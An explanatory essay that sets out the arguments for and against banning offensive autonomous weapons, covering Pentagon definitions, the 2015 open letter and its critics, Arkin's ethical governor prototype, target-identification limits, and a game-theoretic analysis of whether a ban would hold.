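# Offensive autonomous weapons: the case for embracing them and the case for a ban

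## What offensive autonomous weapons are, and how the dispute began

An autonomous weapon system can, once someone activates it, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, many of them built to shoot down incoming missiles. The dispute is mostly about offensive autonomous weapons, which a commander sends out to find and attack targets. In 2013 governments agreed to discuss the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which any state can block a decision. In July 2015 an open letter signed by several thousand scientists and public figures asked for a ban. Some roboticists, lawyers and defence analysts objected that such weapons might spare civilians and that a ban would not hold.

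### How much the machine decides

Most writers start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's standing policy on these weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version said "human operator", but dropping "human" makes little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

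The Pentagon places semi-autonomous weapons below that level. These may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model, so a drone released to hunt any tank of that model is autonomous, even though a human chose the model.

Remotely piloted weapons such as the American MQ-9 Reaper are at the manual end of the scale. The Reaper's crew sits at a ground station and orders each shot. Next are weapons with terminal guidance, in which software steers the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a human has already chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, meaning a flying weapon that waits over an area and then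 dives on a target. Early versions could keep chasing a selected target after the radio link failed, but a human flew them until the final dive. Russia's V2U is at the autonomous end. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition after its deployment in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, was arguably already at this end of the scale in the early 1990s.

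A weapon's place on the scale depends on the rules for its use as well as its engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. Without that rule, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. A weapon's category can also become unclear during a mission. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether anybody has still "selected" the tanks.

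Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object instead that the definition is too broad, since it covers missile interceptors, radar-seeking missiles and even landmines (the Pentagon exempts mines from its policy, but in a separate clause). They would keep the broad wording as a base and add qualifiers for each purpose: lethal or not, aimed at people or at objects, defensive or offensive. Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to say that Britain had no autonomous weapons. In 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that stays close to the American one and adds that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think even that is too broad, since debris from an intercepted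 missile can kill.

### The rules that already apply

The law of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armed conflict is fought, binds anyone who uses these weapons. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The duty to take precautions requires planners to do what is feasible to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the strike if the facts turn out to be different.

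Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review each new weapon before using it, to check that their forces can use it lawfully. The United States never ratified that protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews, one before formal development of an autonomous weapon and one before fielding. Article 51 of the protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Lundgren and Wood argue that a machine able to rewrite its own rules in the field would violate both articles. They therefore object to definitions that make such learning an essential feature of autonomous weapons, because anyone who accepts such a definition has already accepted a ban.

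### Why "offensive" is a hard line to draw

Warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that fires thousands of rounds a minute, as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. In automatic mode it searches for threats, assesses them, aims and fires by itself. It is plainly autonomous, but almost nobody wants to ban it. The Pentagon exempts such weapons from the approval by senior officials that it requires for other autonomous weapons, provided that an operator supervises them, the targets are objects rather than people, and the purpose is local defence against fast or massed attacks.

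That exemption has grown. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the policy in force during the 2015 argument, it covered defending bases and vehicles with people in them, and it expressly excluded selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text also lets such weapons defend drones and uncrewed vessels deployed on operations. An uncrewed boat sent into enemy waters may therefore shoot automatically at what threatens it. Whether that counts as defence depends on whether one considers only the gun's response to the threat or also the boat's mission.

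South Korea's SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun that Samsung developed from 2006 for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), it can spot people two miles away by day, call out warnings, recognise a surrender, and fire a machine gun to a range of 800 metres. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the zone as an enemy, reasoning that no civilians are there.

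Sources disagree about whether Samsung's robotic gun can fire on its own. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said that a human *should* make the final decision to shoot, from which Velez-Green infers that the robot could. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research also says it has an autonomous function. Samsung has denied this more than once, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots cannot automatically fire at what they detect. Human Rights Watch (2012), a critic of the weapon, also described a gun that fires if a human gives the command. Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure, and adds that admitting to an automatic mode would be too damaging for either Samsung or South Korea.

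If the mode exists, the gun is still not offensive in the ordinary sense, because it never advances, but its targets are people rather than missiles. Velez-Green calls it defensive and suggests that a state could prove this by fixing such guns in place, limiting their range, and declaring in policy that they serve only to protect borders. He admits that opportunists could use the defensive label as cover while preparing for something else.

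### The open letter of July 2015

AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. A day later, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others had signed. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-set criteria, and it excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The letter briefly acknowledged that such weapons might save the owner's soldiers and might also lower the threshold for war. Its main argument was that if one major power pushed ahead, the rest would follow in an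 arms race. It warned that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, reach the black market, and end up with terrorists, dictators and warlords.

The signatories defined neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control", though both qualifiers matter. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard, but it roughly requires that humans have enough knowledge of an attack, and enough influence over it, to be answerable for it. A researcher who had refused to sign suggested in The Conversation that the word "offensive" was included for political reasons, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent billions on defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot and would never support a ban that took those away.

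### Galliott's four arguments and Walsh's replies

Two days after the announcement, *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015) called the letter misguided and perhaps reckless. Jai Galliott, an Australian robotics researcher, had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Walsh answered him point by point in The Conversation in August.

Galliott's opening claim was that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because programmers and engineers build it and a commander, a military force and a government decide to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the SGR-A1, which he wrote will, in its automatic mode, identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. The example is poor because Walsh stated a disputed capability as fact, and the range is five times what Velez-Green gives for the gun. Walsh was still right to reject the claim, because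 Galliott had already conceded that humans need not oversee a lethal system while it is in use, and the signatories meant no more than that by "without human intervention". Galliott's argument shows only that people remain responsible for what they build and launch.

Galliott then said that navies already own such weapons, such as the close-in guns on Australian warships. Walsh replied that these are defensive, that the letter concerned only offensive weapons, and that existing weapons can be banned anyway, as anti-personnel mines were. Walsh is right about the wording of the ban. But Galliott had also explained that nobody minds the ship guns because navies use them far out at sea, against fast objects coming straight at the ship, where the risk to civilians is close to nil. He asked why we should not rely on laws that confine a weapon to narrow circumstances. This is the best question in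 Galliott's article, and Walsh did not answer it. Walsh also did not address the fact that the one weapon offered as proof that robots already kill unaided is a border gun, which on most readings is defensive and so outside the ban.

Walsh easily wins the dispute over Galliott's third argument, which supposed that the signatories really feared sentient robots. Galliott thought such robots would never exist, but the letter doesn't mention sentience, and Walsh was worried about swarms of armed quadcopters running quite stupid software. Galliott was partly right about motives, though. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, a signatory said he and the others wanted to avoid exactly the danger of machines with greater-than-human intelligence fighting one another beyond human control.

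Finally, Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" because people still lose legs to recently laid mines and "bad guys" ignore the rules. Walsh listed bans that had worked, including those on biological weapons and blinding lasers, and argued that even the bans that were breached had reduced the weapons' use by stigmatizing them. A few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim as sweeping as Galliott's, so Walsh has the better argument here too. They don't settle whether autonomous weapons are enough like blinding lasers for the precedent to apply. Walsh had conceded, in an article for The Conversation on the day of the launch, that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into an offensive weapon.

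Walsh's most damaging criticism was that Galliott never mentioned the signatories' main argument, which was about where an arms race would end. Walsh was right, and the omission leaves Galliott's article with no answer to the case he was attacking. But Walsh overreached when he listed the US Department of Defense among the supporters of a ban. The department's 2012 policy required three senior officials to approve offensive autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A department that wanted to prohibit these weapons would not have written a procedure for approving them.

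### Welcome, regulate, pause or ban

The titles of these articles are a bad guide to what their authors want. Taken literally, *welcoming* autonomous weapons means building and fielding them under existing law with no new rules. Evan Ackerman, a journalist whose article against the ban Gizmodo quotes at length, came closest to this position in 2015. He thought that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, and that there could be an ethical obligation to develop them if they might reduce casualties. But he wanted them made ethical first. Galliott, whose article has "welcome" in its title, ended by inviting the signatories to join him in arguing for "more effective and practical regulation".

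*Regulating* the weapons means allowing them within limits on targets, places or supervision. The Pentagon sets such limits for itself, and Velez-Green, who opposes a universal ban, wants international ones.

A *pause*, or moratorium, stops development or use until certain questions are answered. Its best-known advocate is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom both camps tend to count as a supporter of the weapons because he thinks robots could one day harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (2015), he wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" but found the call for one premature. That December, in the counterpoint to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he backed a moratorium on development and deployment until researchers could tell whether the humanitarian benefit was real. He preferred regulation to a ban if it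 was, but would not oppose a ban if the benefit proved unattainable.

A *ban* here means a prohibition by treaty, and a pre-emptive ban prohibits a weapon before it is in wide use. The 2015 signatories wanted a pre-emptive ban only on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Many campaigners have since moved to a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the use of the rest. By 2023 Human Rights Watch was asking for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" autonomous weapons.

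## The claim that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians

Arkin's moratorium makes sense only if there is something worth waiting for. He thinks robots are worth waiting for because they could obey the law of war more faithfully than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that soldiers often break the rules, and that engineers can build robots without the weaknesses that lead soldiers to do so. He offers much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

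### How soldiers behave

Arkin relies mainly on an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that US Army medical staff carried out in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated non-combatants by damaging their property or hitting or kicking them when it was not necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17 percent thought troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent. Just under 10 percent said their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, to get a mission done. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as troops with low levels of anger, and those who had lost a team member reported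 more violations.

These grim figures come from units that officials picked because they had the most exposure to combat, HuffPost reported. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the acting surgeon general argued that the troops were not acting on such thoughts. The published counts also differ. Arkin reports that 45 percent of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 44 percent of the same 1,320 soldiers would do so, which leaves 56 percent who would not.

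A bigger problem for Arkin is that the offences are mostly property damage and physical assaults. He hopes for fewer civilian deaths, but none of the figures he takes from Iraq counts civilians killed. A study of Vietnam that he cites comes closer, though it groups witnesses with killers. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. Still, nobody seriously disputes the general premise that soldiers commit violence against non-combatants. Hamm (2025), in *Taming America's Warriors*, a study of American soldiers and marines from 1943 to 2006, also treats such violence as a persistent feature of war.

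Arkin's list of causes includes the desire for revenge after heavy losses, weak leadership when commanders change too often, poor training, unclear orders, frustration, youth, pressure for a high body count, and pleasure in killing. He adds fear, quoting the philosopher Michael Walzer on how it pushes soldiers towards crime. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained".

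Those last three words are the weakest part of his case. Warner and colleagues assessed an ethics course that the Army gave to a brigade in Iraq in the winter of 2007–08. Officers taught their own subordinates in small groups for 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the course, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers admitted to needlessly damaging private property. Three months after it, 5.0 percent of 421 soldiers did, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant had risen from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, relied on soldiers' own reports, and surveyed them at different stages of the deployment, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. But Bell (2024) reviewed US Army surveys for the Red Cross in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* and also found that training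 can change how soldiers behave as well as what they think. The human record that a robot has to beat can therefore improve, and a short course costs much less than a robot. Warner and colleagues also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else, which fits Arkin's view that battle itself is to blame.

Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians on purpose, such as genocide, punishment, looting and strategic advantage. He notes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and should stay that way. But most of these killings are a matter of policy, and a government with that policy would give its robots rules that allow such killings.

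### What a robot could do differently

Arkin's best reason for optimism is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait or move closer and risk being shot, because its owner would lose only a machine. Arkin described this as a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013).

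He also expects robots to judge better under pressure, because engineers can build them without anger or fear. Robots can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of interpreting new information to fit one's expectations, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. They could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and could combine reports from many sources before firing, faster than any person could. A robot working alongside a squad could also record and report abuses, which would be useful in a force where fewer than half would report a comrade's unethical behaviour, and its presence alone might restrain the soldiers.

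Several of these advantages do not depend on letting the machine choose its targets. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is also out of danger and able to wait, and an unarmed camera can record abuses. Autonomy adds speed and ensures that no frightened, angry or tired person makes the decision. This could matter even when the crew is far away, since Arkin cites press reports from 2010 that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

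Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons can also remove restraint. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 percent of 400 American soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. He presents this as a difficulty in making people fight, but it is also a reluctance to kill, which a robot would not have.

### The ethical governor

Arkin went further than most writers on either side by trying to build the technology. With money from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory at Georgia Tech wrote a software prototype in the late 2000s and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks each attack proposed by the control software before the hardware can carry it out.

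Programmers write each rule as a logical condition and label it a prohibition or an obligation. The condition for the ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is true whenever the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war go into a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. The system checks each proposed attack against these rules.

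1. The software turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. The design also gives each target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, λ. If λ is below a threshold τ that humans set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The governor tests every active prohibition. If even one is true, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.
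3. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none is, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release point that would destroy the target, throws out those that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected damage to people and buildings. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it moves to a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it withholds fire.

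The robot fires only if λ is at least τ, every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and the expected harm stays under a ceiling. The ceiling depends on military necessity, which the prototype rates from 1 to 5. The governor permits no harm to civilians or their property at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. The researchers called these values purely hypothetical, but any army using such a system would have to choose real ones.

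In one simulated mission, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs found an enemy convoy of level 2 importance in a zone where it was allowed to attack. A hospital stood a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. Nothing prohibited attacking the convoy, and a standing order required the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor went on to estimate the harm an attack would cause. It began with the bomb, which the researchers had rated 90 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for the missile. It rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital and any that would have damaged the apartment building, then allowed the drone to attack from one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

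The law of proportionality can allow such an attack, and Arkin's group did not hide the harm to civilians. But the result depended heavily on invented data, which gave the bomb a radius of 500 feet for damage to buildings and 2,000 feet for harm to civilians. The hospital could therefore count as spared while people outside it were still in danger. The governor also stops at the first weapon whose expected harm falls below the ceiling, so it never checked whether a missile, with a 20-foot radius for civilian harm, might have spared the taxi, though with a lower chance of success.

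In another mission the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack, even though the control software had ordered it. (The researchers had set that software to attack every enemy it identified, in order to give the governor something to stop.)

In both missions the drone had already identified the enemy with confidence, it had the position of the hospital or cemetery, and a person had told it how important the target was. The researchers called accurate identification "a major assumption" of their work. Their simulation therefore tested whether the rules would block a forbidden attack when the drone had the right facts, not whether a robot could get those facts right. In 2013 Arkin described the project as "baby-steps" and far from anything an army could field. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked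 him whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin said he did not know, and that he had received little or no feedback after submitting it.

### Identifying the target

Every rule in the governor assumes that the target has been labeled correctly. If the recognition software classes a wedding party as fighters with high certainty, the attack may pass every check. Raising the threshold τ makes the robot hold fire more often when certainty is low, which also lets more real enemies go, but it does not prevent mistakes made with high certainty. The objection that a governor is only as good as the identification fed to it is therefore correct, and Arkin accepts the problem behind it. In 2013 he listed target discrimination, and the recognition of people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded, among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve.

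The philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin in the Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He replies that only research can settle what machines will be able to recognise, and that the difficulty varies with the setting. A red cross painted on a hospital roof, for instance, is easy to spot. In October 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard says a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected sites. This is plausible only if someone had loaded the right coordinates and the drone knew where it was aiming. The example also supports putting a governor on human-controlled weapons. Howard points out that Arkin's design would warn a human operator that a war crime might follow, and a crew with such a warning might have stopped too.

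Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) notes that a phone app for blind people could already describe a stranger's age and clothes, and argues that a military version could pick out tanks and uniformed infantry. It probably could, but many wars also involve fighters without uniforms and civilians with rifles, and clothes do not reveal the conduct and intentions that distinguish them. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) rejects the objection on different grounds, arguing that critics treat reliability as a simple measure that one can read off directly. If so, the weapons' defenders cannot rely on a single accuracy figure either, because a weapon that can be trusted against tanks in open desert cannot be assumed to be trustworthy in a market town.

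Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, gave the most practical answer in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They thought engineers were a long way from building machines that could weigh civilian harm against military gain in a crowd, and expected responsible states to begin with strict rules instead. A weapon might be unable to fire, or have to ask a human, if it detected anyone within a set distance of the target. Such a weapon would only need to detect people, which is much easier than working out who they are, but it would be of little use in a city, where most of the civilians are.

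Howard also concedes that nobody can write a rule for every situation. He would add systems that learn moral habits from examples, much as children do. Arkin objects that nobody can predict such a system's choices or get a proper justification from it. But even clear, hand-written rules have this problem if they depend on a neural network trained on examples to label the targets.

### Precision that nobody develops

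Supporters of a ban point to the harm that autonomous weapons might do. Anderson and Waxman's main contribution is the argument that a ban would replace this risk with one that is just as real but harder to see. Under a ban, they argue, armies might never develop machines that misidentify fewer targets, predict civilian harm better or use smaller charges. If a treaty also stopped research, later generations would not know what they had lost. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they admitted that no one could say how much automation might reduce the harms of war, but thought it morally wrong not to seek such gains.

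They are right that a ban could have this drawback and that its supporters should take it into account. But they estimate neither the benefit of the weapons nor the harm, so they cannot show that the benefit is greater. Much of the precision they hope for is possible with human approval. One of their examples is a small robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town, recognises the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. A treaty that allowed such machines would sacrifice much less than they fear. Their argument is strongest against bans on development, like the one Human Rights Watch wanted in 2012, because these could stop useful research on recognition as well as the weapons.

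Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, both of the US Military Academy at West Point, are more specific about the gains. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, they describe weapons that keep checking the target with their sensors as they approach, and suspend the attack if civilians appear or the target does not match. Drones in a swarm could share what each one sees. Because the drones can get close, they would have less need for high explosives. Nasu and Korpela conclude that a ban would be inhumane.

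An abort function is a real safeguard, but a weapon that can only cancel an attack a human has ordered does not select its own targets, so it is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and a ban need not cover it. A ban need not rule out small warheads either, since a human-guided drone can carry them just as well. The two officers' college professors make a good case for better sensors but a weaker one for letting the machine choose targets.

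### Sparing the soldiers

Erich Riesen's case for autonomous weapons rests on protecting soldiers and does not depend on saving civilians. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote for the Blog of the APA in 2022 as a doctoral student in philosophy, he starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser had used to defend remotely piloted drones. The principle is that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death if it can do the job as well without it. Strawser thought objections to autonomous weapons outweighed this principle. Riesen replies that soldiers also suffer depression, trauma and guilt, and bear moral blame for wrongful killings. He argues that if an autonomous weapon performs as well as a human-controlled one, the state ought to use it, because fewer young people would have to make life-and-death decisions.

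Riesen adds that autonomous weapons would spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers, commanders and regulators, which he thinks is better than one person bearing it all. He compares blame to pain, whose badness grows faster than its intensity. Suppose that badness grows with the square of the amount. One person with 100 units of blame then suffers a badness of 10,000, while the total for ten people with 10 units each is only 1,000. This argument assumes that each person's blame shrinks as more people share it, which may not be true. Ten people who knowingly plan a murder are not each one-tenth guilty. Riesen also says that diffuse responsibility will not affect how the weapon behaves. That is true of the machine but perhaps not of the people who build and launch it, since a designer with a hundredth of the blame has less reason to check the software twice.

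His other argument concerns civilians and enemy soldiers. Since losing a robot costs only money, an army could send robots to capture people or destroy their weapons where human soldiers would have to kill. One engineer, John Canning, imagined a machine that aimed at guns and not their owners, so a civilian carrying a rifle for protection would lose only the rifle. Riesen admits that this argument applies equally to remotely piloted machines, which leaves only the relief to operators as a reason to prefer autonomy. He opposes a ban for now and wants research to continue, but does not claim that, all things considered, armies should use these weapons.

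### Better than which humans?

These writers would accept an imperfect weapon. Arkin doubts that a robot will ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but wants it to outperform human soldiers "under comparable circumstances". Howard wants it to perform better than the average soldier. Riesen requires only that it match the average human-controlled system, so a weapon could meet his test without reducing harm to civilians. Anderson and Waxman care about whether a weapon can meet the requirements of the law to a specified level, whether a human or a machine fires it.

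Comparing machines with people is a reasonable way to judge whether using the machines would do good. If a robot kills fewer civilians than people would in the same situations, refusing it because it still kills some would mean more civilian deaths. Many supporters of a ban still believe that fewer deaths are not enough to justify leaving the decision to a machine. Arkin noted in 2013 that Human Rights Watch had called precision-guided bombs a moral imperative in cities, and he thought its call for a ban on robots was inconsistent with that. But precision-guided bombs already existed and commanders could see what they did, whereas Arkin only hoped that such robots could be built.

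The result also depends on which humans the robot is compared with. A robot could easily look better than an exhausted infantryman who has just lost a friend, yet worse than a drone crew with hours of video and a lawyer to consult. Improving on a poor human record does not make an attack lawful, because distinction and proportionality bind the attacker whatever other soldiers might have done. Arkin accepts this and says that nobody may use such weapons until they have been shown to be capable of adequate distinction and proportionality.

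The limits that Arkin (2015) places on autonomous weapons raise the hardest question for his argument. He would confine them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. They would operate alongside soldiers, with a way for humans to override them, and only in high-intensity wars between states. He excludes counterinsurgencies to reduce the chance of the weapons meeting civilians. These precautions are sensible, but most of his evidence about human failings comes from a survey in Iraq in 2006, which was a counterinsurgency. In the wars where he would use the weapons, there should be fewer civilians for them to save.

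## The claim that a ban would fail and would hurt the states that obeyed it

Many opponents of a ban think it could not work, and would object to it even if autonomous weapons did nothing to reduce civilian deaths. They tend to give four reasons together: weapons become autonomous too gradually for anyone to forbid it, states that cheated would gain an advantage over states that complied, the law already prohibits the worst weapons, and modern war leaves armies no choice but to use autonomous weapons. Each reason rests on its own assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

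### Autonomy in small steps

Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield "one small automated step at a time". They begin with their scouting robot, which leaves the trigger to a human. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the human can only veto it. A later version fires on its own and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. A year later, in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), they and Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, called the tipping point between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one "very thin and, in practice, unstable".

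They infer that states could never agree on which weapons a ban covered. Even a weapon's design may not settle whether it is covered, because an operator who has a veto but only two seconds to use it, and who knows only what the robot reports, has no real control. Anderson and Waxman warn that a weapon everyone believes to be automated may be autonomous in effect, because its crew cannot keep up or lacks training.

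The lack of a sharp boundary around autonomous weapons is unlikely to defeat a ban, because blurred boundaries rarely make rules useless. People grow up gradually, yet the law sets a voting age. The Pentagon drew its own line between degrees of autonomy in 2012 and has used it ever since to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons as one "of degree, rather than kind". It still classes a sentry gun that a commander can switch off as autonomous, because the gun selects and attacks targets by itself. A treaty could set an equally definite rule, such as requiring a person to approve every target.

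The argument works better as a warning about what happens after diplomats have drawn a line. The Pentagon settles its own borderline cases, but under a treaty each state would settle them in its own favour and accuse its rivals of doing the same. The important decision may also be made outside the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system itself. If such software draws up a list of targets and a tired officer approves it in bulk, the missiles then fired are not autonomous, even though the officer has decided very little. A ban that applied only to the missile would not cover this case.

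### Inevitable or unenforceable

Anderson and Waxman also called the spread of automation "frankly inevitable". They expected automation almost everywhere but full autonomy only in some cases, and they thought full autonomy would "probably remain rare for the foreseeable future". People who cite them easily stretch their prediction into a claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. They denied that the prediction was a veiled threat, and thought sensible regulation both possible and desirable.

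Their article in The New Republic calls the evolution of these weapons inevitable and also says that a ban would be harder to design and enforce than its supporters assume. If the weapons are inevitable, governments will build them whatever they have promised. If a ban is unenforceable, nobody could catch or punish the governments that broke it. Governments might still obey an unenforceable ban because they saw little use for the weapons or feared the disgrace, while an easily monitored ban might fail because a great power broke it openly and nobody dared to respond. So even if inspectors would struggle, it doesn't follow that every army will build the weapons.

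The history that Anderson and Waxman themselves cite counts against the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. They grant that the ban on poison gas survived the twentieth century "with very considerable effectiveness", although they regard the landmine treaty as an exception. They expect bans to erode when a weapon greatly helps whoever has it, as happened with submarines and military aircraft. On that view, the future of a ban depends on how useful autonomy is in weapons, which nobody can infer from the automation of cars and trading software.

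### When only one side obeys

The New Republic article also makes the best-known argument against a ban, that it would not restrain the actors most inclined to abuse the weapons and would give them an advantage if everyone else had given up even researching them. A simple game shows what this argument depends on. Suppose states A and B both sign a ban, and each then either obeys it or secretly builds the weapons. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first.

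| | B obeys | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two states, A and B, can each obey a ban or cheat. A state does best as the only one with the weapons (a payoff of 4) and worst as the only one without them (0). If both have them, both have paid for an arms race and neither has an edge (1). If neither has them, both are better off (3). If B obeys, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by obeying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by obeying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. A state that obeyed anyway would get 0, which is the outcome that opponents of a ban fear.

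But this table assumes that nobody ever discovers the cheating. Suppose instead that an honest state has a probability *p* of finding out in time to build the weapons itself, which leaves both states with 1. A lone cheat can then expect 4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. That is more than the 3 for obeying only if *p* is below one third. The honest state's expected payoff rises from 0 to *p*. With an even chance of discovery, the table becomes:

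| | B obeys | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A cheats** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does best to obey if the other obeys and to cheat if the other cheats, so the ban can hold or collapse depending on how much they trust each other. In this example, A should obey if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to obey. The general threshold is (1 − *p*)/2*p*, where *p* is the chance that cheating is discovered. If *p* rises to 80 percent, A should obey even if it thinks B has only a one-in-eight chance of obeying.

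The argument therefore works only if *p*, the chance of discovering the cheating in time, is low. Discovering it when the drones arrive is too late. Anderson and Waxman mention that states may defect from any arms treaty, and that the problem is worse when the technology also has civilian uses, but they do not estimate the chance of discovery. It may well be low, since the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be software, though whether inspectors could find it is a separate question. But if a software update is enough to convert a drone, an honest state could also convert its own drones quickly once it discovered the cheating. That would limit the harm to the honest state, provided it had continued research and testing. The argument in The New Republic is therefore much stronger against a treaty that forbids research than against one that forbids only deployment or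 use.

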